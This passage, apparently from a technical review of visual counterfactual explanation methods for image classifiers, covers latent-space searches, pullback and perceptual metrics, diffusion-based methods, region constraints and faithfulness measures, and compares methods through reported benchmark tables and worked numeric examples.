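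Long codes make this easier, as large pictures do, because many small changes add up. Suppose a code has 512 numbers, a common length for image generators, and each number changes the log-odds of the target class by 0.2 per unit. Moving every number by 0.05 in the favourable direction raises the log-odds by 512 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 5.12, enough to take the probability from 8% to 94%. The whole move is about 1.1 long, while a typical code lies about 22.6 from the origin, so the picture may hardly change. With a code of 20 numbers, the same shifts would raise the log-odds by only 0.2.

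REVISE's success with the MNIST 7 in Altmeyer and colleagues' demonstration is therefore weak evidence that it would work on photographs. A longer code can improve image quality by preserving more of the original image, but it also gives the search more ways to change the class without changing anything a person would notice.

The pixel penalty in REVISE adds to the problem because it favours the smallest pixel change that flips the class, which is often adversarial. Zaher and colleagues judged every REVISE image in their visual comparison to be adversarial. They also tested VSGD, which minimises only the classification loss, much as Latent-CF does. Without the pixel penalty, the faults were different. One image had misaligned eyes and an ambiguous class, another showed a stretched face with distortions under the chin, and a third showed a leaf with an unnatural point.

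### A decoder that learned adversarial patterns

The decoder itself can also be at fault if its training involves the classifier. Martinsson's (2026) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models using Conditional Counterfactual Generation*, shows this on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The classifier detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, which should appear as a lighter area at the bottom of the lungs.

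Martinsson's decoder receives the image's code together with a score between 0 and 1. Keeping the code and changing the score produces a counterfactual without a search. Training combines two tasks. In the first, the decoder receives the classifier's actual score and has to rebuild the original X-ray. In the second, which Martinsson calls consistency training, it receives a random score and has to produce an image to which the fixed classifier gives that score.

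In the table, agreement is the R² between the requested score and the classifier's score. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. Lower reconstruction loss is better.

| Version | Agreement | Reconstruction loss | Effect of changing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | −1.41 | 1.73 | None |
| With consistency training | 0.993 | 3.84 | Adversarial patterns |
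| More weight on reconstruction | 0.993 | 2.71 | A subtler pattern |
| With a perceptual loss | 0.990 | 3.68 | Clearer images, still with patterns |
| Editing codes, with a new classifier for codes | 0.842 | 71.7 | White areas appear in or leave the lungs |
| Code editor and autoencoder trained together | 0.990 | 4.58 | None visible |

The decoder ignored the requested score without consistency training. Adding the training made the classifier's output follow that score almost perfectly, so the explainer would have looked nearly perfect if only validity had been checked. But the images contained patterns that were absent from the originals and did not look like fluid. The average difference over 1,000 X-rays showed the same patterns, so the decoder was adding much the same thing to every patient's image.

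Neither changing the weights of the two tasks nor using a perceptual loss based on LPIPS removed the patterns. In the last version in the table, the classifier's score followed the requested score, although Martinsson could see no change in the images. A change too small to see would explain both observations, but the thesis does not test this.

Moving the whole problem into latent space produced the first medically sensible images but, as in *Clarity*, it required a second classifier trained on latent codes. Martinsson compared average difference maps and found signs that the two classifiers had learned fairly different patterns, so an explanation of one may not describe the other. The evidence comes from single training runs, most of which ended before performance had levelled off, and no radiologist assessed the images. These limits make it less certain that the images are medically sensible,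 but they hardly weaken the finding that near-perfect agreement can come from an adversarial pattern.

Martinsson points out that the patterns reveal that the classifier is vulnerable to them, but they do not show a doctor what the classifier normally uses to recognise effusion.

### Measuring a step in latent space by its effect on the image

Plain distance between codes is a poor measure because the decoder stretches some directions and shrinks others. A pullback metric corrects for this by measuring a step in latent space by what it does to the decoded image:

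1. Take a small step v away from a code z.
2. Use the decoder's Jacobian to find the resulting change in the image, which is approximately J(z)v.
3. Measure the size of that change, and use the result as the length of v.

With ordinary pixel distance in the third step, the squared length is

‖v‖² = vᵀ J(z)ᵀ J(z) v

Suppose a code has two numbers. Raising the first by 0.1 changes the image by 5 units of pixel distance, and raising the second by 0.1 changes it by 0.5. The two steps are equally long in plain latent distance, but the first is ten times as long under the pullback metric. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and a geodesic is a path that no small adjustment can shorten.

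The choice of distance in step 3 strongly affects the search. Zaher and colleagues describe RSGD, a method by Pegios and colleagues that uses the pixel distance. RSGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix JᵀJ. In the example, if the classifier's gradient is the same for both numbers, the search moves the second a hundred times as far as the first, because changing the second has much less effect on the image. The method therefore favors class changes that alter the pixels only slightly, and adversarial changes alter them least. A variant, RSGD-C, measures the change in the last layer of the classifier being explained. This takes the task into account but gives the measure the same vulnerabilities as the classifier.

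A pullback metric also doesn't distinguish real images from unreal ones. It measures how much the decoder's output changes, so a short path between two good images can still pass through malformed ones if the decoder can produce them.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues try to solve both problems with Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG). The method replaces pixel distance with distance between the features of a robust classifier, one trained to keep its predictions under small adversarial edits. Such a classifier responds less to faint noise and more to shapes and textures that people can see, so an adversarial change no longer counts as a short move. PCG uses the robust classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, only to measure distance, so the classifier it explains doesn't have to be robust.

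If hₖ(x) stands for the activations in layer k of the robust network, the metric on images is

G(x) = Σₖ wₖ Jₖ(x)ᵀ Jₖ(x)

where Jₖ is the Jacobian of hₖ. The weight wₖ is 1 divided by the number of activations in the layer, so that large layers do not dominate. The default version uses five layers, from the first to the last stage of the network, to cover both fine texture and overall shape.

PCG optimises a whole path of codes, z₀ to z_T, with T = 10 in most experiments. It minimises the path's energy, which adds up the squared feature changes between neighbouring images:

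E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ T ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

Squaring the step lengths favours even steps as well as a short path. Two steps of 5 contribute 25 + 25 = 50, while steps of 9 and 1 cover the same distance but contribute 81 + 1 = 82.

In the first phase, PCG encodes the input and an arbitrary training image that the classifier already assigns to the target class. If the input is a cat that should become a dog, the training image might be a photograph of an unrelated dog. PCG draws a straight line between the two codes, keeps both ends fixed and adjusts the points between them for 200 steps to reduce the energy.

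In the second phase, it lets the dog's end of the path move and minimises E + λ · ℓ(f(g(z_T)), y′) for another 300 steps. A shorter path has less energy, so the first term moves the endpoint back towards the cat, while the classification loss keeps it in the dog class. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps.

PCG re-anchors the path at the same intervals. It finds the image on the path closest to the input that the classifier assigns to the target class, makes it the new endpoint and discards the path beyond it. It then inserts new points to restore the original number and continues. PCG starts from a real image of the target class and works back toward the input, whereas REVISE starts at the input and stops soon after it crosses the boundary.

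The rising weight makes a large difference. With λ fixed at 0.0001, the endpoints stayed very close to their inputs, at an LPIPS distance of 0.05, but only 37% kept the target class. With λ fixed at 4, 87% did, but the distance rose to 0.51. With the rising schedule, 95% kept the target class at a distance of 0.21. The choice of starting image mattered much less. When Zaher and colleagues ran PCG with 15 different dogs for each cat, the results differed from one another by about a fifth as much as two randomly chosen dogs do.

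### The comparison on animal photographs

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other latent searches on AFHQ, a set of photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. All five used the same image generator, StyleGAN2, with an added encoder. FID compares the counterfactuals with real images of the target class, and robust FID makes the same comparison using features from a robust network. LPIPS measures how far each counterfactual is from the input.

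| Method | Flip rate | FID | Robust FID | LPIPS | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.93 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

The semantic margin measures how much closer a counterfactual lies to real images of the target class than to real images of other classes. It is the average distance to the 16 nearest training images from any other class minus the average distance to the 16 nearest from the target class, again using robust features. If a counterfactual meant to show a dog lies on average 4.0 from the nearest dogs and 4.7 from the nearest other animals, its margin is 0.7. A negative margin means that the counterfactual lies closer to images of other classes.

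REVISE had the highest flip rate and the lowest margin. The classifier almost always assigned its images to the target class, but on average they lay closer to animals of other classes than to those of the target class. The two RSGD methods had margins near zero, so accounting for the decoder's distortion helped but did not move the images clearly into the target class.

These results favour PCG partly because of how Zaher and colleagues measured them. They chose the metrics and introduced the semantic margin themselves, and PCG and much of the evaluation both use robust features. They avoided the most direct form of circularity by scoring with a separate network, a robust Inception-V3, but that network and the one PCG uses were both trained adversarially and probably ignore many of the same details. They also measured the share of an edit that follows the directions a given metric allows,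 and the best method depended on the metric. RSGD scored highest when the metric used pixels, at 0.82 compared with 0.65 for PCG, and PCG scored highest when it used robust features. REVISE, which penalises pixel distance, likewise had the smallest squared pixel distance on all three data sets.

PCG also has an advantage on FID and the semantic margin because it starts from a real image of the target class, while the other methods start from the input. No reported experiment starts the other methods from such an image or runs the complete PCG procedure with ordinary features, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the robust metric and how much from the starting point.

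There are also reasons to question the baselines. The code for RSGD was not public, so Zaher and colleagues wrote their own version. The original metric for variational autoencoders includes a term for changes in the decoder's uncertainty, which can be large at the edge of the training data. StyleGAN2 gives no such uncertainty, and their version omits the term. They also gave every method 500 steps and mention no early stopping, although REVISE normally stops when the class flips. VSGD in particular has no distance term to keep it from moving further away after the flip.

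The ranking seems credible for these data, but the size of PCG's lead is much less certain. A second table for what appears to be the same default version of PCG gives a robust FID of 7.1 and a semantic margin of 0.42, instead of 9.1 and 0.74. The LPIPS of 0.85 for REVISE is also surprisingly large for images that supposedly stay close to their inputs. But PCG also had the best FID and LPIPS with ordinary features, and even the lower margin of 0.42 is well above the 0.05 of RSGD-C.

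Part of the problem lies in the classifier. When Zaher and colleagues ran VSGD on a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one, its FID fell from 25.4 to 13.2 and its robust FID from 39.7 to 16.6. PCG on an ordinary classifier still did better, at 8.5 and 9.4. But someone who needs to explain an ordinary classifier cannot replace it with a robust one. PCG keeps the ordinary classifier and steers the edit away from changes that the robust network barely responds to, even if the ordinary classifier relies on them.

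The method also needs a generator and a robust network that suit the images. It cannot make up for a generator that represents the data badly, and Zaher and colleagues expect the metric to be most trustworthy when the generator and the robust network cover roughly the same kind of image. A robust network trained on ImageNet meets that condition for cats and dogs, but chest X-rays like those in the Chalmers thesis would probably require one trained on X-rays.

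## Generators that produce sharper counterfactuals

A better search cannot recover detail that the decoder cannot produce, so many researchers have replaced the plain autoencoder with a stronger generator. They used adversarial generators and occasionally normalizing flows. Diffusion models have since become a major approach, which *FiRe* (2026) attributes to how well they capture what real images look like.

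### Adversarial generators with an added encoder

A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses the adversarial loss described earlier to train a generator that turns random codes into images. The generator never has to reproduce a particular photograph, so its training does not favour the average of several possible images, which is the main cause of blur. For the same reason, the GAN has no way to find the code of a given photograph, so researchers add an encoder or search for a code whose image matches the photograph. They then change the code, and the generator produces the counterfactual.

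The match is rarely exact, as the null-edit test showed for portraits. When the generator alters a chin but renders it sharply, there is no visible sign that the generator caused the change.

Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, compare several designs. EBPE trains a GAN to produce images with the classifier confidence the user requests. StylEx couples the generator to the classifier during training, then tests which numbers in each image's code affect the prediction. C3LT keeps a trained generator unchanged and trains networks to move codes from one class to another.

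Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) object to two of these designs in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. StylEx needs a new generator for every classifier, and its developers had not shown that it works on the hundreds of classes in ImageNet. C3LT relies on a conditional GAN, which has already learned what each class looks like. If C3LT turns a lioness into a lion, the generator might add a mane even if the classifier ignores manes.

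GANs have had mixed results on medical images. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) report in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* that earlier GANs for retinal photographs drew unrealistic blood vessels or lost the original colour. They suspect that the codes mix features of the patient with camera type and lighting, so changing one also changes the others. StyleGAN, a later design, produced highly realistic retinas, but signs of disease appeared before the classifier changed its decision.

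### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a network F that maps an image to a code of the same length through steps that one can undo exactly. Running it backwards on an unchanged code returns the original image, so there is no reconstruction error apart from rounding. A flow also gives the exact probability density that it assigns to an image:

log p(x) = log p(F(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The first term on the right is the density of the code under a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The second term, where J is the Jacobian of F, corrects for stretching. If F doubles every value in one dimension, an interval of width 0.1 becomes an interval of width 0.2. The same probability then covers twice the width, so the density of x is twice that of its code, and the correction is log 2. A flow trained with class labels gives its own estimate of log p(x | y′), the quantity in the formal definition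 of plausibility.

A normalizing flow's code is as long as the image. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has a code of 196,608 numbers, so many small adversarial changes can add up. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* that flows trained on pixels may learn local correlations instead of what the picture shows. An earlier method, ECINN, uses an invertible network and moves its codes in a straight line towards another class. Haselhoff and colleagues note that ECINN trains the classifier and the generator together, so it explains its own classifier and not an existing one.

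Lenkiewicz and colleagues avoid the long code by running the flow inside an autoencoder. Their method, PLACE, encodes the image as z and searches for a new code z′ that minimises

λ₁ · max(0.55 − p(y′ | g(z′)), 0) + λ₂ · ‖z − z′‖ − λ₃ · log p(z′ | y′) + λ₄ · LPIPS(x, g(z′))

The first term is zero once the classifier gives the decoded image a probability of at least 0.55 for the target class. The second and fourth keep the code and the image close to the original, and the third favours codes with a high likelihood under the flow for the target class. The decoder g then produces the counterfactual.

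Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared PLACE with REVISE and Clarity by using each method to change whether the person in a CelebA portrait smiles. All three methods changed the predicted class every time.

| Method | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is better) | Log density of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.952 | 442.67 | −1,909 |
| Clarity | 0.244 | 105.01 | −2,210 |
| PLACE | 0.21 | 124.27 | −1,951 |

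REVISE produced by far the worst images, but they got the highest density, even though its objective has no density term. One possible reason is that a Gaussian is densest at its centre, but almost no real image has a code near there. With 512 numbers, a code exactly at the centre has a log density about 256 higher than a typical code. The flow also scores only the code, so faults in the decoder don't affect the density.

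PLACE had the highest density on MNIST, at −120.7 compared with −134.1 for Clarity and −135.7 for REVISE. But PLACE maximises density directly, and Lenkiewicz and colleagues do not score the quality of the digits. The flow can be inverted exactly, but it only maps one set of codes to another. The autoencoder around it still discards detail, and the researchers do not measure how much. They also leave a comparison with diffusion methods to future work.

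### Diffusion guided by a classifier

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes a clean image x with random noise ε:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, and a network learns to predict ε from x_t. The model generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time.

A counterfactual has to resemble its input, so the process starts from a partly noised version of the input. Suppose a is 0.25, so that the original image has half its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. A single pixel that was brighter than its neighbours by 1 now differs by 0.5, which the noise easily hides. But the noise in the average of 100 pixels is only 0.087, so a patch of that size with the same difference in brightness still stands out. Large shapes therefore survive, while the process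 has to fill in fine detail again.

Augustin and colleagues built DVCE on this principle in 2022, and later methods have kept its outline. It has five steps:

1. Add noise to the input up to step 100 of 200.
2. Estimate the clean image x̃ from the noisy one by subtracting the predicted noise.
3. Run the classifier on x̃ and compute the gradient that raises the target class.
4. Compute a second gradient that reduces the distance between x̃ and the input, measured as the sum of absolute pixel differences.
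5. Remove a little noise, shifting the result along both gradients, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

DVCE scales the classifier gradient and the distance gradient to the same length, then weights them by 0.1 and 0.15. These weights worked across different images and classifiers. With an earlier method, Blended Diffusion, Augustin and colleagues could not find settings that worked for several images, even with one classifier.

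The second step is necessary because an ordinary classifier has not been trained on noisy images. DiME, another method from 2022, instead runs the whole denoising process at every step to get a clean image. Oueslati and colleagues count around 1,800 steps for each counterfactual. DVCE's single-step estimate takes much less computation, but it is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so early on it is blurred for the same reason as an autoencoder's output. *FiRe* notes that errors in this estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

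The finished image is usually sharper than a plain autoencoder's because the model doesn't compress the image into a short code, and its random steps produce one possible version of each detail. The model still has to replace detail that the noise erased, including detail unrelated to the class. As the mammography experiment showed, this can flip predictions even when no classifier guides the process.

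Augustin and colleagues avoided the problem they saw in conditional GANs by using a diffusion model trained without class labels, so that class features would have to come from the classifier. Ilanchezian and colleagues applied the method to photographs of retinas. It took just over a minute per image, and viewers could not distinguish the results from real photographs.

### Cone projection

Guidance by an ordinary classifier often makes almost no visible change to an image. Augustin and colleagues found this with a Swin transformer, a widely used image classifier, even when they ran it on the denoised estimate. In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023), a diffusion model guided by an ordinary classifier removed lesions from diseased retinas, but the lesions it added to healthy ones were hardly noticeable. Removal may be easier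 because the noise already hides small lesions.

A robust classifier gives clearer guidance but is less accurate. Cone projection combines its gradient with that of the ordinary classifier. Let v be the gradient of the ordinary classifier and w that of the robust one. If w lies within 30° of v, DVCE uses w. Otherwise it moves along the edge of a cone around v, in the direction

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

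where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v.

Augustin and colleagues treat the robust gradient as a way to remove noise from the ordinary one. Every direction inside the cone, which extends 30° around the ordinary gradient v, raises the ordinary classifier's score for the target class. A small step along the cone's edge raises the score about 87% (cos 30°) as much as an equally long step along v.

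Farid, Schrodi and colleagues argue in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) that the robust classifier determines most of what the viewer sees. They measured the angle between the two gradients while generating counterfactuals for 100 images. It exceeded 60° in about 98% of cases, so DVCE applies the projection nearly all the time. Such large angles are unsurprising, because two random directions in 196,608 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. In their examples, using only the robust classifier gave much the same images as using it with the ordinary one. In the 2023 retinal experiments, the robust classifier alone also did almost as well.

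The formula strengthens this objection. Since w⊥ is perpendicular to v, a small step along w⊥ barely changes the ordinary classifier's score. Suppose the method turns a horse into a zebra, with w⊥ adding the stripes and v adding a faint pattern. The pattern could then raise the score while the viewer attributes the increase to the stripes. However, the approximation holds only for small steps, and the ordinary classifier may well start responding to the stripes once they are clear.

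A high flip rate cannot distinguish these two cases. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) ran DVCE on seven ImageNet classifiers, one of them with random weights. With cone projection, 99% of the images made for AlexNet, a non-robust classifier, received the target class, compared with 84% for the robust classifier and none for the random network. The explained classifier therefore influences whether an image receives the target class, but these figures do not identify the visible features it uses. The images are best read as ones that the non-robust classifier assigns to the target class, drawn largely with features that the robust classifier associates with that class.

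### The autoencoder inside latent diffusion

Diffusion on full-size images is slow, so latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion add and remove noise in the latent space of an autoencoder. Farid and colleagues use such a model in LDCE, which also does not need a robust classifier. LDCE encodes the input and adds noise to the code. At each step it estimates the clean code, decodes it, runs the classifier on the resulting image and computes the gradient with respect to the code. After the last step, the decoder produces the counterfactual.

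Farid and colleagues also followed the classifier's gradient through the latent space without diffusion, and obtained only imperceptible adversarial changes. The autoencoder alone therefore does little to protect against such changes, as one would expect with such long codes.

LDCE filters the classifier's gradient to suppress adversarial changes. A latent diffusion model trained with class labels or text provides its own direction for making an image more like the target class. At every position in the code, LDCE compares this direction with the classifier's gradient, keeps the gradient where the angle between them is below a threshold (between 45° and 55° in the experiments), and sets it to zero elsewhere. The filter only removes parts of the classifier's gradient, whereas cone projection adds a direction from another network.

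The filter can still make the explanation misleading by removing the wrong parts. In the post-office example, a diffusion model trained on ordinary digits would not associate the printed bar with 7s, so the filter would probably remove the change an auditor needs to see. The filter may also let some noise through, because Stable Diffusion has four numbers at each position, and about 9% of random directions in four dimensions lie within 45° of any given one.

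Farid and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. L1 is the sum of absolute pixel differences from the original, and L2 is the square root of the sum of squared differences.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 84.0% | 23.9 | 6,453 | 24 |
| LDCE without the filter | 98.4% | 21.7 | 12,337 | 41 |
| LDCE with a class-conditional model | 83.1% | 14.0 | 12,375 | 42 |
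| LDCE with Stable Diffusion | 84.4% | 21.0 | 11,577 | 41 |

The filter seems to work as intended, since the flip rate fell by about 15 points while the images became more realistic. But all versions of LDCE moved the image nearly twice as far as DVCE did. Farid and colleagues explain that the diffusion model handles the main content and the decoder "just fills in" the fine detail. They consider this detail unimportant, but it matters if the classifier relies on texture.

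They do not report how far the autoencoder moves an unedited image, but this can be estimated from the 25.65 decibels measured for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a mean squared error of 0.0027, or an L2 distance of about 23 for a 256 by 256 pixel image. Encoding and decoding alone would then move an image about as far as a finished DVCE counterfactual, and would account for about a third of the squared distance in the last row of the table. The estimate is only approximate because it combines figures from two papers. The same calculation for the FLUX autoencoder gives a distance of about 12, so a wider code reduces this distance but doesn't eliminate it.

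LDCE also distorted some faces and bodies, especially in pictures with several objects. Farid and colleagues attribute this mainly to the diffusion model.

Their best evidence that LDCE can reveal something true about a classifier comes from real photographs. They took images that ResNet-50 had misclassified and generated counterfactuals of the correct class. One counterfactual gave a young bald eagle a white head, which suggested that the classifier fails on eagles too young to have one. They found 50 new photographs online for each suspected error. The classifier was wrong on 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the painted wooden spoons and 48% of the closed-toe sandals. Retraining its last layer on half of the photographs reduced the error rates on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%, respectively. A comparison with adult eagles would have strengthened the case, but this test does not depend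 on how convincing the generated images look.

Researchers are still developing the latent approach. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), for example, presents a method meant to generate counterfactuals for foundation models, which are large models trained for general use.

### Restricting the edit to one region

Diffusion methods often change parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the class. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which an earlier method turned a jay into a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the head and feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so a viewer could not tell which change had affected the classifier.

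Their method, RCSB, allows changes only inside a chosen region R, where R is 1 inside the region and 0 outside:

(1 − R) · x′ = (1 − R) · x

RCSB uses a generator trained to fill in missing parts of images. The generator works on pixels and starts from the image with a damaged region, so the classifier receives the intact surroundings at every step. RCSB also runs the classifier on a denoised estimate of the image and smooths the classifier's gradients over successive steps. In the main experiments, generation starts 60% of the way up the noise scale, which preserves some of the original content inside the region.

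The user can draw the region or have a segmentation program outline an object. RCSB can also find a region automatically. It calculates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction, adds up the contributions in small square cells and selects the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the image.

Sobieski and colleagues tested RCSB on three pairs of ImageNet classes, editing in both directions. Each cell gives the FID and then the flip rate. A sorrel is a reddish-brown horse.

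| Method | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 33.1, 57.8% | 46.9, 99.0% | 46.6, 98.5% |
| LDCE, class-conditional | 84.2, 88.0% | 71.0, 100% | 102.7, 99.0% |
| RCSB, 10% of the picture | 8.0, 94.7% | 17.2, 100% | 23.0, 100% |
| RCSB, 30% of the picture | 13.0, 99.7% | 30.2, 100% | 41.1, 100% |

Part of RCSB's lead comes from restricting the edit to a small region. If 90% of an image is an untouched photograph, its feature statistics will resemble those of photographs even if the edit is poor. FID rises in every column when the region grows to 30%, and most of the advantage over DVCE disappears for the cats. The LDCE figures are identical to those Farid and colleagues published, so Sobieski and colleagues probably did not rerun the method. FID depends on the number of images, so the comparison with LDCE is less reliable than the one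 with DVCE.

The constraint does establish that something inside the region changed the prediction. Sobieski and colleagues go further and say that it allows causal conclusions about the classifier's reasoning. In one example, they changed the prediction from cat to tiger by editing only the paws, and separately by editing only the snout. But when they edited arbitrary regions covering 10% to 20% of the image, the class flipped in 88% to 97% of cases. If almost any region is enough, success with the paws does not show that the classifier normally relies much on paws. The edit shows a change that is enough to alter the decision, but the original decision may have depended on something else.

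A fixed region can also become unsuitable as the image changes, a criticism *FiRe* makes of RCSB. *MaskDiME* (2026) addresses this with a mask that follows the classifier's gradients during generation. *CLEAR* (2026) instead combines region preservation with a flow in latent space.

### Editing named concepts

Oueslati and colleagues limit edits to labelled attributes, such as "smiling" or "young". Their method, C-VCE, gives a diffusion model a concept bottleneck, which is a layer that describes each portrait by these attributes. The user switches an attribute on or off, and the diffusion model redraws the portrait to match. At each step, the gradient of an external classifier determines where the image may change. Elsewhere, C-VCE pulls the image's code back towards that of the original.

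When adding a smile to CelebA portraits, C-VCE had a lower average pixel difference than L-DVCE, a latent version of DVCE (0.0156 compared with 0.0227), but a slightly lower flip rate (97.9% compared with 99.8%). A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of L-DVCE's, some of which had glowing teeth. L-DVCE preserved the person's identity slightly more often, in 95.1% of cases compared with 94.5%.

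C-VCE uses the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, so the unedited parts of a portrait match the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original pixels. An experiment by Oueslati and colleagues suggests that this has a noticeable effect. When they tried to add beards to women, C-VCE flipped the class in only 1.3% of cases, but the portraits still differed from the originals by 0.0182 on average, more than in the successful smile edits. Failed attempts at the edit may explain some of this difference, but the noise and the autoencoder probably account for much of it.

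L-DVCE flipped the class in 74.8% of the same cases by pasting facial hair onto the women's faces. Oueslati and colleagues count it as a strength that C-VCE does not do this, because bearded women are very rare in CelebA and the pasted beards looked artificial. But the classifier does usually detect a beard on a woman's face, which matters to someone studying its behavior and can be seen from L-DVCE's unconvincing images but not from C-VCE's realistic ones. The diffusion model learned from CelebA's labels what a beard looks like and who has one, and the external classifier only influenced where the edit could go.

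## Realistic images that misdescribe the classifier

The bearded women in CelebA are one example of a wider problem. A generator learns what real images look like from its own training data, so its images can look equally realistic whether the classifier is sound or badly flawed. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that methods such as REVISE rely on a second model to learn what is realistic, and that the resulting image may be plausible without describing the classifier. Checking that the classifier assigns the target class doesn't help, because very different images can all receive that class. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that such methods explain one black box with another. A viewer cannot tell whether a change reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's model of real images or a quirk of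 the search.

Kelly and colleagues may have seen this when they used a GAN to explain classifiers of brain scans and skin lesions. The GAN's counterfactuals were much more alike than the original images. They attribute the similarity to a shortcut the GAN learned, possibly made worse by shortcuts in the classifiers. But the images alone don't show which model was responsible.

### Edits that come together, and features a decoder cannot draw

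Suppose a face generator learned from portraits in which people who smile usually wear lipstick. One direction in its latent space changes both, and it has no direction that changes only one. Let s be the amount of smile and l the amount of lipstick, each from 0 to 1. Two classifiers calculate the log-odds of "smiling" as follows:

- Classifier A: 4s − 2
- Classifier B: s + 3l − 2

Classifier A uses only the shape of the mouth, while B relies mostly on lipstick. The table gives the probability of "smiling" for a portrait that starts with neither feature.

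| Edit | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| Smile and lipstick together | 88% | 88% |
| Smile only | 88% | 27% |
| Lipstick only | 12% | 73% |

The generator can produce only the first two rows. Moving along its only direction has the same effect on both classifiers, so a search returns the same image for each. A viewer who notices the smile would probably conclude that both classifiers work properly.

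Haselhoff and colleagues found a similar bias in their own smile classifier. Its decisions depended on prototypes (typical examples of each class), which looked female when decoded. The classifier also performed worse on men and was less certain about them. Counterfactuals for individual portraits, whether from their method or others, had not revealed the bias.

A decoder can also hide a classifier's fault if it cannot draw the feature involved. Suppose an X-ray classifier has learned that films from one hospital, which carry a small metal marker, usually show disease. Its log-odds of disease are 5 × marker + haze − 3, where the marker is 0 or 1 and haze measures cloudiness in the lungs. It gives a clear film without the marker a 5% probability of disease, and adding the marker would raise this to 88%. The decoder loses small details and never draws the marker, so no change in the code affects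 those pixels, and the classifier's gradient there doesn't affect the search. The search adds haze instead, until it exceeds 3 and the class flips. A radiologist who saw the resulting convincing picture of diseased lungs would conclude that the classifier bases its prediction on the lungs.

If the clear film already has the marker, the reconstruction loses it, as it did the bright line in the earlier X-ray example. The probability then falls from 88% to 5% before any edit. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) lists missing objects and inherited biases among the faults of generators, and avoids them by changing the classifier's representation of an image instead of generating a new image.

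### What the classifier has learned, as a distribution

Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness in the same form as plausibility. A faithful counterfactual satisfies

x′ ~ p_θ(x | y′)

where θ stands for the classifier's weights. The draw now comes from the distribution that the classifier has learned for the target class, and not from the real images of that class. An image with the corner bar from the post-office example can therefore be faithful without looking anything like a 7.

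An ordinary classifier gives the probability of a class for an image and has no explicit distribution over images. Altmeyer and colleagues derive one from the logits, the raw scores that the classifier turns into probabilities. They define the energy E(x | y′) as the negative of the logit for the target class y′, and the density is proportional to e^(−E). If the target class is the digit 7 and two images have logits of 10 and 7 for that class, the first image is about 20 times (e³) as likely as the second under the learned distribution.

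To draw from this distribution, they start with a random image and repeat the following step 500 times:

x ← x − (φ/2) · ∇E(x | y′) + σ · r

Here r is random noise, φ is 2 and σ is 0.01. Each step moves the image towards a higher logit for the target class and adds a little noise. They draw ten such images for each counterfactual.

The result is a questionable record of what the classifier has learned, for two reasons. First, the theory behind this sampler requires noise of √φ, or about 1.41, which is roughly 140 times the amount used. Reducing the noise is common practice because it speeds up sampling, but the sampler then mostly moves towards images with extreme logits instead of drawing typical ones. Second, ordinary training doesn't fully determine the learned distribution. Adding 5 to every logit for any image with a dark corner would leave all the classifier's probabilities unchanged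 but make those images about 148 times as likely under that distribution. Two classifiers could therefore give the same probabilities for every image but have different distributions, so a counterfactual could be faithful to one classifier and not the other.

Altmeyer and colleagues measure both properties by distance. Implausibility is the counterfactual's average distance from a sample of real training images of the target class. Unfaithfulness is its average distance from the images sampled from the classifier. For image data, they use structural dissimilarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Averaging over many images prevents a single unusual one from dominating the score, but even a perfect 7 then has an implausibility above zero, because 7s differ from one another.

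### Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals

Their method, ECCCo, searches the pixels directly and uses no generator. It minimises

ℓ(f(x′), y′) + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | y′) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

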